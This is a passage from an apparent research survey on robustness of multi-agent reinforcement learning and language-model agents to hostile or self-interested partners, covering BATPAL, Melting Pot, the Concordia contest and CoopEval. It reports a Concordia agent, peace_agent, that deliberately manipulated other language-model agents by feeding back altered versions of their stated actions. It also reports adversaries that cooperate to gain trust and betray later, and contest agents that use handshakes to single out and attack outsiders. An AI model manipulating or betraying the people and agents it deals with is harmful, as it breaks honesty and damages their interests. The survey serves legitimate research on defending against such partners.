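
1. Draw either no adversary or a victim and a severity group, with equal probability for each type.
2. Let the adversary for that group play with the current team, and separately with the reference team to measure its severity.
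3. Update the adversary to lower the current team's return. A penalty that grows steeply near the edges of the group keeps its severity in range.
4. Train a belief network to predict the true type from what each agent has observed, and train the team's policy with that belief as an input.

So the adversary in each group is the most harmful one the algorithm can find within that range. Mild adversaries stay mild during training, so the team meets several kinds of bad behaviour instead of many copies of the worst kind.

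Kazari and Dán tested BATPAL with four severity groups in StarCraft II battles, a foraging game and a game in which agents spread out to cover landmarks. Each method faced the same ten attackers. The table shows results without an attack and with one attacker that minimises team reward, which no method had met in training. StarCraft II scores are win rates. The other scores are returns, rescaled so that 0 is a poor result but not a zero reward. The last column is for a team that knew the attacker's type and had trained against it.

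| Test | BATPAL | Li and colleagues | Ordinary training | Known attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging, no attack | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Foraging, attack | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Landmarks, no attack | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Landmarks, attack | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| StarCraft II, five units, no attack | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| StarCraft II, five units, attack | 0.72 | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
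| StarCraft II, ten units, no attack | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| StarCraft II, ten units, attack | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.87 |

BATPAL lost no performance when no adversary was present, even though its training prior made an adversary far more likely than not. This is good evidence that caution need not lower performance if an agent can tell when it is unnecessary. Li and colleagues' method fell to 0.59 in the foraging game without an attack, although they had found no such drop in their own tests, which used a different version of the game. The loss from caution evidently depends on the task as well as the method.

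The last column helps show how much of each loss was avoidable. In the five-unit battle, the attacker reduced the ordinary team's win rate from 96% to 0%, but a team prepared for that attacker still won 75% of the time, so most of the loss was avoidable. In the foraging game, preparation would have prevented only about a third of the loss. This comparison tends to overstate the benefit of preparation, because a team that knows its attacker can usually do better than its security value.

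The theory behind BATPAL is less convincing than the experiments. Kazari and Dán prove that, with $K$ groups, the best worst-case policy for group $k$ has regret of at most $(k/K)(V_{\max}-V_{\min})$. But the untrained reference team already meets this bound, because an adversary in group $k$ lowers the team's return by at most that amount and no team can do better than $V_{\max}$.

Without the belief, the win rate against the same attacker in the five-unit battle fell from 72% to 33%. Giving the policy the true severity group instead of an estimated belief did no better, at 34%. Kazari and Dán explain that severity does not identify the kind of attack. Another possible reason is that the belief network is recurrent and the policy network is not, so removing the belief network may have removed most of the agent's memory.

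Ten fixed attackers are also an easier test than a new attacker trained against the finished team. Researchers kept defeating the Go programs by training new attackers in this way. BATPAL took 2.4 to 4.2 times as long to train as an ordinary team, slightly longer than the other robust methods.

### Depending less on teammates

Another approach is to make agents rely less on one another, whoever turns out to be hostile. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* (2023) trains a team without any adversaries, but changes the reward at each step to

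$$r_t-\lambda I(h_t;a_t)$$

The mutual information $I(h_t;a_t)$ measures how much the agents' histories reveal about their actions. Penalizing it discourages agents from reacting to every detail they see, including a traitor's moves. In six StarCraft II tasks, the penalty protected teams better than several worst-case methods did, and it added only 3% to 17% to training time across the experiments. But when the penalty weight $\lambda$ was too large, agents ignored their histories and performance collapsed even without an attack.

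The penalty applies to trustworthy and untrustworthy information alike. In the cat-and-dog game, it would discourage Bob from relying on the light, which Alice can misuse, and from looking through the gap in the wall, which shows him the truth.

*Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026) disrupts the interaction between teammates during training without changing the reward. In each episode, the algorithm splits the team into two random groups and hides the parts of each group's observations that reveal most about the other group. It sometimes also replaces the smaller group's actions with the ones least connected to what the larger group is doing. In StarCraft II, these replacement actions are often retreats.

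The trained teams learned to cover for each other. For example, when a medical unit stopped healing, damaged soldiers went to it and then returned to the fight. In a battle with eight soldiers, the team won 88.4% of games with one soldier disabled, while most other methods did much worse. This training directly addresses the lost-ally problem, but a missing soldier is a milder threat than one that works for the enemy. Lee and colleagues also tested deliberate attacks, with similar success, but did not compare their method with BATPAL or with the method of Li and colleagues.

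### A partner that waits to betray

*Deception in Social Learning* (2021) raises the possibility of a malevolent agent cooperating to gain trust so that it can do more harm later. Fixing each partner's type for an episode still allows for such an agent, because it is hostile from the start, but rules out a loyal teammate that an attacker takes over halfway through.

Suppose the repeated game above lasts nine rounds, and the last four count five times as much as the others. The solo plan guarantees a total of 50. If a hostile partner obstructs in every round, the Bayesian agent trusts it only once and finishes with 48. If the partner instead helps for the first five rounds, the agent's belief that it is hostile falls below 0.01%. The partner then obstructs in the last four, and the agent needs all four obstructions to change its mind. It finishes with 20, which is 30 less than the solo plan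 guaranteed.

The agent applied Bayes' rule correctly but was wrong about how hostile partners behave. If it had known that they always help for five rounds and then always obstruct, it would have learned almost nothing from early help. It would have entered the sixth round with a belief of about 13% that its partner was hostile, lost that round, switched to the solo plan and finished with 50.

In a true equilibrium, the agent's beliefs would allow for an adversary that waits before betraying it. A trained belief network reflects only the adversaries used in training, and these may never have discovered the advantage of waiting. *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (2022) suggests a way to search for such behaviour, by rewarding agents for misleading others about their roles. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024) proposes anomaly detection as a defence against deception, but detection may come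 too late if one betrayal does most of the damage.

The nearest test of BATPAL used two attackers that balanced harm against the risk of detection. In all four environments, BATPAL trailed the team that knew its attacker by more when facing one of these two than when facing the openly destructive attacker. In the five-unit battle, it trailed by 31 percentage points instead of 3. The other attacker, which put more weight on looking normal, did not consistently widen the gap. Both attackers hid by acting almost normally rather than by waiting to attack.

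### How many adversaries, and in what environment

Li and colleagues allow one adversary per episode, as does the main version of BATPAL. Kazari and Dán also trained a ten-unit team for up to three. That team won 32% of battles with two adversaries that minimised team reward, and none with three. The number of possible groups of adversaries also grows, from 10 with one adversary to 120 with three. Lee and colleagues limit the smaller group to half the team because stronger attacks can prevent learning.

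All these methods need a simulator, the team's reward function and control over every loyal member's training. The Bayesian methods also need the adversaries' identities during training. Researchers also choose tasks that a team can still complete after a betrayal. Li and colleagues used a battle of four soldiers against three, so that one traitor left an even fight. The mutual-information experiments added units because a traitor made the standard battles unwinnable. Choosing such tasks is sensible for comparing defences, but it favours cases where much of the loss is avoidable.

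In a two-player game, an agent with a hostile partner has no allies. Recognizing that the partner is hostile can therefore only help the agent decide when to fall back on what it can achieve alone.

### Strangers who may be adversaries

A hostile stranger poses a different problem from a traitor in a team that trained together. Fujimoto, Chatterjee and Ganguly (2022), in *Ad Hoc Teamwork in the Presence of Adversaries*, argued that research on unfamiliar partners should include hostile ones, and found only one earlier study that did. Their examples included power plants that must coordinate with other operators' systems, where agents may join at any time and an attacker has a strong motive.

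Training an agent for partners who may be hostile is hard for several reasons. No known defence works against all attacks on machine-learning systems. An attacker may secretly control an apparent ally, so the agent has to learn to cooperate and be suspicious at the same time. The agent may also need to treat an adversary differently from an unskilled partner, which makes success harder to define. Researchers would have to specify how often adversaries appear, how varied they are and how the reward depends on them.

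Researchers have since worked on parts of this programme separately. *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024) studies varying numbers of unknown teammates but, like *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025), keeps the usual assumption that all teammates collaborate. Li and colleagues, and Kazari and Dán, allow for hostility, but the loyal teammates come from the same training run.

Combining the two is difficult because judging whether a partner is hostile requires knowing how loyal partners behave. Suppose a well-meaning stranger follows another convention, which looks like obstruction half the time in the repeated game. The agent considers only hostile partners and loyal ones that help 95% of the time, so after ten rounds it is 98% sure that the stranger is hostile. Working alone is reasonable while the agent and the stranger keep failing to coordinate, but an agent that is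 sure of hostility has little reason to learn the stranger's convention. More evidence cannot correct the mistake, since Bayes' rule gives no probability to a type that the prior left out.

An attacker can also exploit a prior that includes the right types but gives them the wrong probabilities. Aggarwal and How (2026), in *Beyond Bayesian Nash*, consider a team looking for a flag that its opponents have hidden in one of three places. A team that plans for probabilities of 60%, 10% and 30% may do badly if the opponents shift them to 0%, 5% and 95%.

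One remedy is to minimise the largest regret, which requires no prior. In a single round of the game with the joint and solo plans, the joint plan has a regret of 2 with a hostile partner, and the solo plan has a regret of 1 with a helpful one. If the agent chooses the joint plan with probability 1/3, its expected regret is 2/3 with either partner. Its expected payoff is then 3.33 with a helpful partner and 1.33 with a hostile one.

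Aggarwal and How consider it too cautious to minimise the largest regret over every type when some types are very unlikely. They include only types that are reasonably common under the assumed distribution, which gave much better worst-case results than a Bayesian equilibrium in their flag games. This protects a team when opponents shift probability among the common types, but it assumes that rare types stay rare. If the designer treats hostile partners as too rare to include, the agent again chooses the joint plan every time.

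## Melting Pot: tests with unfamiliar partners and mixed motives

Every method of training an agent depends on a guess about which partners it will meet, so designers need tests with partners they did not choose. Melting Pot is a collection of such tests, mostly in mixed-motive games. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, with 21 games and about 85 tests. In one of their examples, a maker of self-driving cars doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic. In either case, the cars have to cope with drivers they never met in training.

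### How a test works

A Melting Pot test, called a scenario, combines a familiar game with unfamiliar players. The game, including its map and rules, is the substrate, and the unfamiliar players are bots called the background population.

1. Researchers train a group of agents in the game by any method they like, but without access to the bots.
2. They freeze the agents' parameters and put some of the agents into the same game with some of the bots. The agents can still react to what they see during an episode.
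3. They score the agents by their mean return.

If $c_i$ is 1 for a player under test and 0 for a bot, and $m$ players are under test, the score is

$$\bar R=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{N}c_i\,\mathbb{E}[R_i]$$

The bots' returns do not count toward the score. Most bots are agents that the designers trained by rewarding a particular behaviour, such as always defecting. For more complicated behaviour, the designers wrote short scripts that switch between trained skills.

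In resident mode, the agents under test outnumber the bots, and a few bots may disrupt cooperation that worked well among the agents. In visitor mode, the bots are the majority, and an agent may be unable to recognise their conventions and adjust to them. Some scenarios split the players evenly.

In universalisation mode, every player is a copy of one agent, with no bots. This exposes free riders and agents that can do only one job. In a game where players keep two linked chemical cycles running, one group averaged 237.9 points per player in training but 1.5 when every player was a copy of the same member.

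A paper can use Melting Pot games without running the Melting Pot test. *CoDreamer* (2024), for example, uses several of the games but gives every player the same total reward and leaves out the unfamiliar partners.

### Clean Up and the eight-player prisoner's dilemma

Clean Up has seven players, who earn 1 point for each apple they eat. Apples grow in an orchard, but growth slows as a nearby river gets dirtier and stops once pollution passes a threshold. A player has to leave the orchard to clean the river, so each would rather eat while the others clean. Players can also zap one another, which removes the target from the game for 50 steps.

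In one scenario, four agents under test share the game with three bots that eat apples and never clean. In another, the bots clean for 250 steps and then eat for 250, so the agents should clean while the bots eat. Some bots clean only while at least two other players do.

Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix has eight players who walk around collecting green resources, which stand for cooperation, and red ones, which stand for defection. When one player zaps another, both receive a payoff that depends on what they are carrying. If a share $p$ of the agent's resources is green and a share $q$ of its partner's is green, the agent earns

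$$1-p+3q$$

Two pure cooperators therefore earn 3 each, and two pure defectors earn 1 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns 4 and the cooperator earns 0. The player who earns less, such as an exploited cooperator, also loses its resources and sits out for 200 of the episode's 1,000 steps.

### Training on collective reward

Leibo and colleagues trained agents with each of three reinforcement learning algorithms (A3C, V-MPO and OPRE), once with every agent maximising its own reward and once with every agent maximising the group's average reward. The second version turns a mixed-motive game into a common-payoff game during training. Comparing the two versions is therefore a fairly direct test of how the common-payoff assumption affects agents that later meet players with other interests, although none of the algorithms was designed for zero-shot coordination.

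Overall, agents trained on collective reward did worse in the tests than agents trained on individual reward. These are the scores for V-MPO, the best algorithm on average, in the two games above.

| Partners | Individual reward | Collective reward |
|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | | |
| Training partners | 7.3 | 18.6 |
| Two bots that defect | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| Seven bots that cooperate | 21.3 | 6.0 |
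| Seven bots that retaliate after two defections | 33.3 | 10.1 |
| Copies of itself | 7.2 | 18.3 |
| **Clean Up** | | |
| Training partners | 0.0 | 188.6 |
| Three bots that never clean | 0.0 | 28.4 |
| Four bots that mostly clean | 280.5 | 354.5 |
| Copies of itself | 0.9 | 13.5 |

Leibo and colleagues suggest that defectors can exploit agents trained on collective reward, because these agents meet only cooperators in training and so learn only to cooperate.

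Results from the prisoner's dilemma give this explanation some support. Two defectors among eight players cut the collective-reward agents' score from 18.6 to 6.2, slightly below the score of agents that had evidently learned to defect.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the largest gaps between individual-reward and collective-reward agents come from scenarios with cooperative bots. Individual-reward agents earned 21.3 by exploiting seven unconditional cooperators. They earned even more with bots that retaliate, probably because a defector in a group of eight can move on to another victim before being punished. Collective-reward agents scored lower in these scenarios mostly because they didn't exploit anyone, which is not a vulnerability. On average across the games, the bots earned more when they played with collective-reward agents.

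The score of 6.0 with seven cooperators is still surprisingly low, since these agents earned three times as much with each other. The removal rule may partly explain this. Under the payoff formula, two players' earnings differ by four times the difference in their green shares, so when two mostly cooperative players meet, the one with the larger green share earns less and has to sit out. The bots also carried some red resources, so an agent that cooperated more fully than they did would have lost most of its encounters.

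### Other games that test the explanation

Two other games fit the explanation better. In Commons Harvest: Open, 16 players pick apples, which grow back only in patches where some apples remain. With V-MPO, collective-reward agents earned 65.7 in training, 24.5 when two greedy bots replaced two of them, and 13.4 with six greedy bots. Individual-reward agents earned about 16 in all three cases, because they had already stripped the patches in training. In a stag hunt with seven bots that always hunted hares, collective-reward agents earned 3.7 and individual-reward agents earned 20.8.

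Defectors cannot explain the results in the next table, which are again for V-MPO.

| Game and partners | Individual reward | Collective reward |
|---|---|---|
| Pure Coordination: seven bots that always choose one colour | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Bach or Stravinsky: bots that always choose Bach | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| Commons Harvest: Partnership: twelve reliable partners | 35.1 | 4.6 |
| Commons Harvest: Partnership: six greedy bots | 38.7 | 52.1 |

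In Pure Coordination, two players earn 1 each if they have gathered the same colour, so nobody can gain by defecting. The Bach or Stravinsky bots are stubborn, and the agent does best by joining them. Leibo and colleagues cite this game as an example of their explanation, but its test scenarios contain no defectors. In Commons Harvest: Partnership, two players have to guard a room of apples together. There, the collective-reward agents did badly with trustworthy partners and comparatively well with six greedy ones, the opposite of what the explanation predicts. (With twelve greedy bots they fell behind again, earning 52.6 to the other agents' 102.4.)

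Leibo and colleagues mention another problem that probably explains some of these cases. When a whole group shares the reward, most of an agent's reward comes from other players' actions, so it is hard to learn which of its own actions helped. An agent may also learn to do very little and collect its share. This can hurt an agent even before it meets unfamiliar partners. In Pure Coordination, collective-reward agents scored lower in training, at 3.0 against 4.1, and in a version of Commons Harvest where a single player can guard a room, they scored 26.1 against 99.4. Such agents are poorly trained in general, which is a different problem from being too trusting.

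Clean Up shows why a designer might still want collective reward. Agents that maximised their own reward never learned to clean, so they had no apples in training. The collective-reward agents lost most of their reward to three free riders but still scored 28.4. In the test with copies, their score fell from 188.6 to 13.5, which suggests that some agents had learned to clean and others to eat, and that neither kind could do both.

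Training with individual reward does not guarantee robustness either. In Territory: Rooms, nine players start in separate rooms and earn rewards from the walls they have claimed. A zapped player is out for the rest of the episode. When one agent joined eight aggressive bots, the three algorithms scored between 5.7 and 27.3 with individual reward and between 4.3 and 15.3 with collective reward. An agent trained directly on this scenario scored 273.4, so nearly all of the shortfall was avoidable.

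The explanation also covers this case if it is broadened to say that agents are prepared for the kinds of behaviour that occurred in their own training. Individual reward produces defectors in the prisoner's dilemma, so the agents get used to them. In Territory: Rooms, individual reward apparently produced few attacks, at least for the algorithms that earned more than 200 points each in training.

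Leibo and colleagues trained each version only once per game, so some of the differences may be down to chance.

### Melting Pot 2.0

In *Melting Pot 2.0*, Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) expanded the collection to over 50 games and 250 scenarios and allowed players in the same game to have different roles. They also ran each training method three times. Collective-reward agents again did worse overall and were again the only ones to do significantly better than random in Clean Up. But they now also did best in the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and two versions of Commons Harvest.

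The reversal in the prisoner's dilemma matters because that game had seemed the clearest example of training on a common payoff making agents exploitable. Between the two releases, the researchers changed the scenarios, the computing set-up and how two of the algorithms handle rewards of different sizes, and they didn't test which change caused the reversal. They describe their results as a rough guide to what standard methods can do. It is therefore safer to say that collective reward can make agents fragile than that it usually does.

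Agapiou and colleagues also show that their scoring can be misleading. To compare games, they rescale returns so that the best agent in a scenario gets 1 and the worst gets 0. In the Coins game, an agent that moved at random did so badly that every trained agent appeared successful, although none had learned to cooperate. In one cooking scenario, the random agent scored highest because it stayed out of the way of competent bots, while trained agents interfered with them.

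Agapiou and colleagues train agents, which they call exploiters, directly on a test scenario to show how high a score is possible. In several scenarios the exploiters did no better than random, including the Clean Up scenario with free riders, where an agent that cares only about its own reward has little reason to clean. A low exploiter score therefore doesn't prove that the loss was unavoidable.

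### The 2023 contest

Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Melting Pot Contest*, report on a public competition in four of the games: Clean Up, the eight-player prisoner's dilemma, Territory: Rooms and Allelopathic Harvest. Allelopathic Harvest is a bargaining problem because the berries its 16 players plant ripen faster if everyone plants the same colour, but the players prefer different colours.

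The organisers wanted to measure how well an agent achieves its goals in ways that also benefit others. They tested entries on 51 scenarios that the teams had not seen, running each for up to 80 episodes. A score of 1 meant matching the best result from *Melting Pot 2.0*, and eight of the 23 teams in the final evaluation scored higher.

The winning entry was a set of hand-written rules for each game. The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* describes such an entry from the team Marlshmallows, apparently the winner. In Territory: Rooms, its agents begin by turning and firing their claiming beam in a fixed sequence. If a neighbour doesn't do the same, they treat it as a stranger and attack it when they can reach it. In the prisoner's dilemma, they prefer the red resources, which represent defection. In Clean Up, they line up along a wall, and after 35 steps the two nearest the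 water start cleaning. These two leave to eat if they see enough other players in the river.

The opening sequence works like the handshakes in adversarial diversity training, where agents identified their training partners and sabotaged everyone else. Here the handshake increases the agents' own return, so the contest rewarded it. A cooperative agent that didn't know the sequence would also be attacked. Another leading team also looked for ways to tell its own agents from outsiders and cooperate less with them.

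None of this broke the rules. The score counted only the returns of the agents under test, and some of the practice scenarios, such as a visit to a group of unconditional cooperators, directly reward exploitation. The appendix compares the agents' returns with the bots' and concludes that the agents' own average is not enough to measure cooperation.

#### What the ability profiles show

Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, tried to find out which abilities lay behind the contest scores. The organisers had labelled each scenario with the kinds of cooperation it called for. Tešić and colleagues kept seven of these labels, including reciprocity, forgiveness and following conventions, and fitted a statistical model to each entry. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model predicts the entry's score in a scenario as

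$$\prod_{j=1}^{7}\lambda_j,\qquad \lambda_j=\begin{cases}\theta_j & \text{if the scenario calls for ability } j\\ \rho & \text{if it does not}\end{cases}$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the entry's estimated ability, and $\rho$ is its base rate, which reflects how well it does when a scenario doesn't call for an ability. Small differences in the base rate matter because the seven factors are multiplied together. Two entries had base rates of about 0.85 and 0.76, so their predicted scores in a scenario that called for none of the seven abilities would be $0.85^7\approx0.32$ and $0.76^7\approx0.15$.

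Higher-scoring entries had higher base rates but were not consistently better at cooperating. The three entries from one high-scoring team had reciprocity estimates of 0.41 to 0.42, while an entry from another team reached 0.83. Some lower-scoring entries were also better at following conventions. Tešić and colleagues conclude that the leading entries may have gained much of their advantage in scenarios where cooperation brought little benefit.

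This fits the hand-written rules, but the profiles are indirect evidence. The model estimates reciprocity from high scores in scenarios that call for it, so an agent that scored well by exploiting reciprocators would be rated as good at reciprocity. Some labels applied to only a few scenarios. The model also does not account for which of the four games a scenario belongs to, so an apparent ability could partly reflect skill at one game.

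### Partners with varied social preferences

If agents are prepared only for behaviour they met in training, designers could give the training partners different attitudes to other players. Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, did this with an idea from psychology. Social value orientation describes how much a person cares about their own outcome compared with other people's. The researchers express it as an angle $\theta$ and train each partner to maximise

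$$r\cos\theta+\bar r\sin\theta$$

where $r$ is the partner's own reward and $\bar r$ is the average reward of the other players. At 0° the partner is selfish, at 45° it cares equally about its own reward and the others' average, and at −90° it would be purely hostile.

In a common-payoff game, $r$ and $\bar r$ are equal, so the formula becomes $r(\cos\theta+\sin\theta)$. The bracket is positive for every angle between −45° and 135°, so all partners in that range want the same outcome. Varying their attitudes makes their interests differ only if $r$ and $\bar r$ differ.

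Madhushani and colleagues used angles of −15°, 0°, 60° and 75° in two-player versions of the stag hunt, Chicken and the prisoner's dilemma. They froze the resulting partners, trained a selfish agent to play its best response to them, and tested it with unfamiliar partners from *Melting Pot 2.0*. In the stag hunt, the agent learned to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. In Chicken, it learned to give way to aggressive partners and take advantage of mild ones.

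In the prisoner's dilemma, the agent learned to defect against everyone, because each of its training partners had learned either to cooperate or to defect regardless of what the agent did. Defecting is the best response to both kinds of partner, so training with a mix of them gives the agent no reason to cooperate. Cooperation can pay off with a partner that reacts to the agent's moves, such as tit-for-tat. Under the payoffs in the table near the start, which this version also used, always cooperating with tit-for-tat earns 30 over ten rounds, while always defecting earns 14.

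The table compares this agent with one trained against selfish partners and with the selfish partners themselves. Scores in each scenario run from 0 for the worst agent to 1 for the best.

| Game | Trained with varied partners | Trained with selfish partners | Selfish partners themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 0.876 | 0.856 | 0.850 |
| Chicken | 0.696 | 0.745 | 0.723 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.738 | 0.777 | 0.754 |

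Training with partners that had varied goals helped only in the stag hunt, and only slightly. In a five-player game about picking mushrooms, training with selfish partners saved at different stages of their training worked best. Varied goals among partners are therefore not enough to prepare an agent for mixed motives. For the prisoner's dilemma, the training partners have to respond to the agent's actions, as the random strategies used by Weis and colleagues did.

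More recent work focuses on recognising partners. In *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025) store records of how teammates and opponents behaved, retrieve the relevant ones during play, and use them to generate the parameters of the agent's policy. They report that this works better than earlier methods with unseen teammates and opponents, including in Melting Pot games. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* describes a later contest that switched to language-model agents.

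### Bots that never adapt to the agent

Melting Pot's bots may defect, attack or retaliate, but nobody trained them against the agent they are testing. The exploiters learn to do well against the bots, whereas an adversarial policy learns to defeat the agent. A good Melting Pot score therefore shows that an agent can handle the behaviour the test's designers thought of, but it is little evidence of how exploitable the agent is. The Go programs, for example, beat ordinary opponents but lost to an attacker trained against them.

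The Marlshmallows agents would be an easy target for such an attacker. They identify teammates in Territory: Rooms by looking for a fixed sequence of moves, and their code is public. A bot that copied the sequence would presumably pass as a teammate and could then attack at close range. The contest could not reveal this weakness because its bots were built before the agents and were not designed to imitate them.

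Researchers could test for such weaknesses by freezing each entry and training new background players against it, some to maximise their own reward and others to minimise the agent's. They would also need to estimate how much of the loss the agent could have avoided. In Clean Up, for instance, an agent facing six hostile players might earn almost nothing however well it was trained, because they could refuse to clean and zap it whenever it came near the orchard.

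## Language-model agents with self-interested or misleading partners

Melting Pot's bots can zap an agent or strip its orchard but cannot talk to it, whereas a language-model agent's partner can also make promises, ask for information and lie. Developers also train language models to be helpful rather than training them in a common-payoff game, although the effect can look similar. *Loyal Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a seller who asks a buyer's agent how flexible the buyer is on price. A frank answer helps the seller and costs the buyer money, so an agent that gives one is treating the seller as a teammate. This behavior is only analogous to that of the agents in earlier sections, and the causes may differ.

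Experiments have directly shown some of the earlier failures in language models. Pairs of language models misread each other's signals in the cat-and-dog game, and a small Gemma model learned to keep cooperating with a partner that mostly defected. It is less certain that language models can be extorted within an episode. Weis and colleagues found this weakness in small sequence models that had learned to work out a best response from the history of play. Language models may share it because they also adapt to what they read while their parameters stay fixed, but those experiments did not test any language models.

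### The Concordia contest

Concordia is a simulator in which language models act out a story. Each agent reads a description of its situation and writes what it will try to do, and another model, the Game Master, decides what happens. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* reports on a late-2024 contest in which 25 teams entered agents. Every agent ran on Gemma 2 9B, a small model, and the teams wrote only the code around it, such as its memory and prompts. Using the same model made the comparison fair, but the scores are weak evidence about today's much stronger models.

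The five settings were friends choosing a pub, merchants haggling over fruit, workers deciding whether to strike, villages negotiating a defensive alliance, and reality-show contestants who talk before playing games such as the prisoner's dilemma. As in Melting Pot, the agents under test were sometimes the majority and sometimes visitors among unfamiliar characters. Some characters were naive altruists, some were stubborn, and some cooperated only with cooperators. A few of the final scenarios had characters who offered no opportunity to cooperate.

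An agent's score was its own return, rescaled so that 0 and 1 were the lowest and highest possible in that scenario. The organisers treated this as a measure of cooperation because they had tried to design scenarios in which an agent could do well only by finding gains for both sides. The average score was 0.426. They ranked the entries using Elo, the chess rating system, which compares agents in pairs. Only five entries did significantly better than a simple baseline called the rational agent.

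Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Skill at persuasion was the main difference between the best entries and the baseline, while the lowest-scoring entries were weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour. These diagnoses of skill are rough because the organisers labelled whole settings. Only the reality show had the label for following conventions, so a low score for that skill could have come from anything else that made the setting hard. Several teams reported that their agents had done much better in the practice scenarios, which suggests that the teams had fitted their code to those scenarios.

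The five highest-ranked entries then played with one another and the baseline. The entry previously ranked first finished last of the six by Elo, and the entry previously ranked fourth finished first. Ratings with one set of partners therefore predicted results with another set poorly.

At least one agent in the contest, peace_agent, was also deliberately manipulative. It repeated other agents' stated actions back to them in altered form to steer their reasoning. Its designers described the contest as zero-sum, even though the organisers had built the scenarios to reward mutual gains. Since the score counted only an agent's own return, it could not distinguish an agent that found a good deal for both sides from one that talked its partner into a bad deal.

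### Defection in single meetings

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used payoff tables instead of stories to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, with and without reasoning. The models played every match-up in four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma and a three-player game about contributing to a public good. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points.

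When players met only once, every model except GPT-4o almost always defected, whether or not it used reasoning. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games. Defecting is the correct response to the instruction in a single prisoner's dilemma, so it would be odd to call it a malfunction. Most of these models therefore lack the weakness of the Melting Pot agents that cooperated with everyone, at least when the payoffs are this explicit. But they lose the gains from cooperation even with partners who could have been induced to cooperate.

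Tewolde and colleagues then added one of four mechanisms to each game:

- **Repetition.** The same players meet again with 80% probability after each round, and see what happened in the last three rounds.
- **Reputation.** Players change partners every round and see the new partner's recent record. A fuller version also includes the records of that partner's earlier partners.
- **Mediation.** A player can hand its decision to a mediator, whose published plan may depend on who else has done so.
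- **Contracts.** Players can agree on payments to one another that depend on what each of them does.

The models wrote and voted on the mediation and contract proposals themselves. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which users gradually switch to the models that earn more.

| Mechanism | Average score | After users switch |
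|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.321 | – |
| Reputation, fuller records | 0.227 | – |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Without a mechanism, defectors exploit the more cooperative models, so switching removes those models. When a mechanism is in place, switching instead removes the models that fail to cooperate when cooperation would benefit them.

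Repetition can sustain cooperation through the threat of future defection. In this prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each player 1, and a lone defector gets 3 while its partner gets 0. The game lasts five rounds on average, so steady cooperation gives each player an expected total of 10. If a player defects from the first round and its partner responds by defecting in every later round, the player's expected total is only $3+4\times1=7$.

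In theory, reputation can sustain cooperation in the same way, but the models cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no record. Fuller records lowered the score. This is discouraging for first meetings, where the agent may have only a record of how the partner treated others.

#### How a contract changes the partner's incentives

Suppose both players in the same prisoner's dilemma sign a contract under which a lone defector pays the cooperator 2 points. Someone else enforces the payment. The payoffs become:

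| With the contract | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| **Agent defects** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

The partner now gets 2 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects, whatever the agent does. So a completely selfish partner will cooperate, even if it doesn't trust the agent and will never meet it again. Any payment above 1 has this effect, because it takes away more than a lone defector gains by defecting.

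The contract also raises the agent's security value from 1 to 2. If a hostile partner signs and then defects, the agent still gets 2, because the payment fully offsets what it would have lost by being exploited in the original game.

This protection depends on the partner signing. A selfish partner has a reason to sign, because otherwise both players defect and each gets 1. A hostile partner can refuse, and the agent is then guaranteed only 1. Contracts also need an enforcer and a reward that one player can transfer to another, and Tewolde and colleagues note that such transfers are often impossible.

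Players can earn very different amounts even when their average payoff is good. Under contracts, Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.138, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude averaged 0.557 and GPT-4o 0.450. The researchers describe Claude as sometimes overly nice in these games. The benchmark measures how much the players earn, and none of its partners was trying to do harm.

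A sensible mediator instead protects the agent by cooperating for both players only if both delegate, and defecting for a player that delegates alone. Delegating then gives the agent a payoff of 2 with another delegator and at least 1 with anyone else, so it can offer to cooperate without lowering its security value. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate, which helps explain why mediation scored lower than contracts until users switched away from those models.

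### Alliances that nobody enforces

*Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies promises that no one enforces, using a game based on the board game Risk. Four players fight over 12 territories, and each has a secret pair of regions to capture. They can negotiate in private and send each other troops, but only one can win, and the only penalty for breaking a deal is how the others react.

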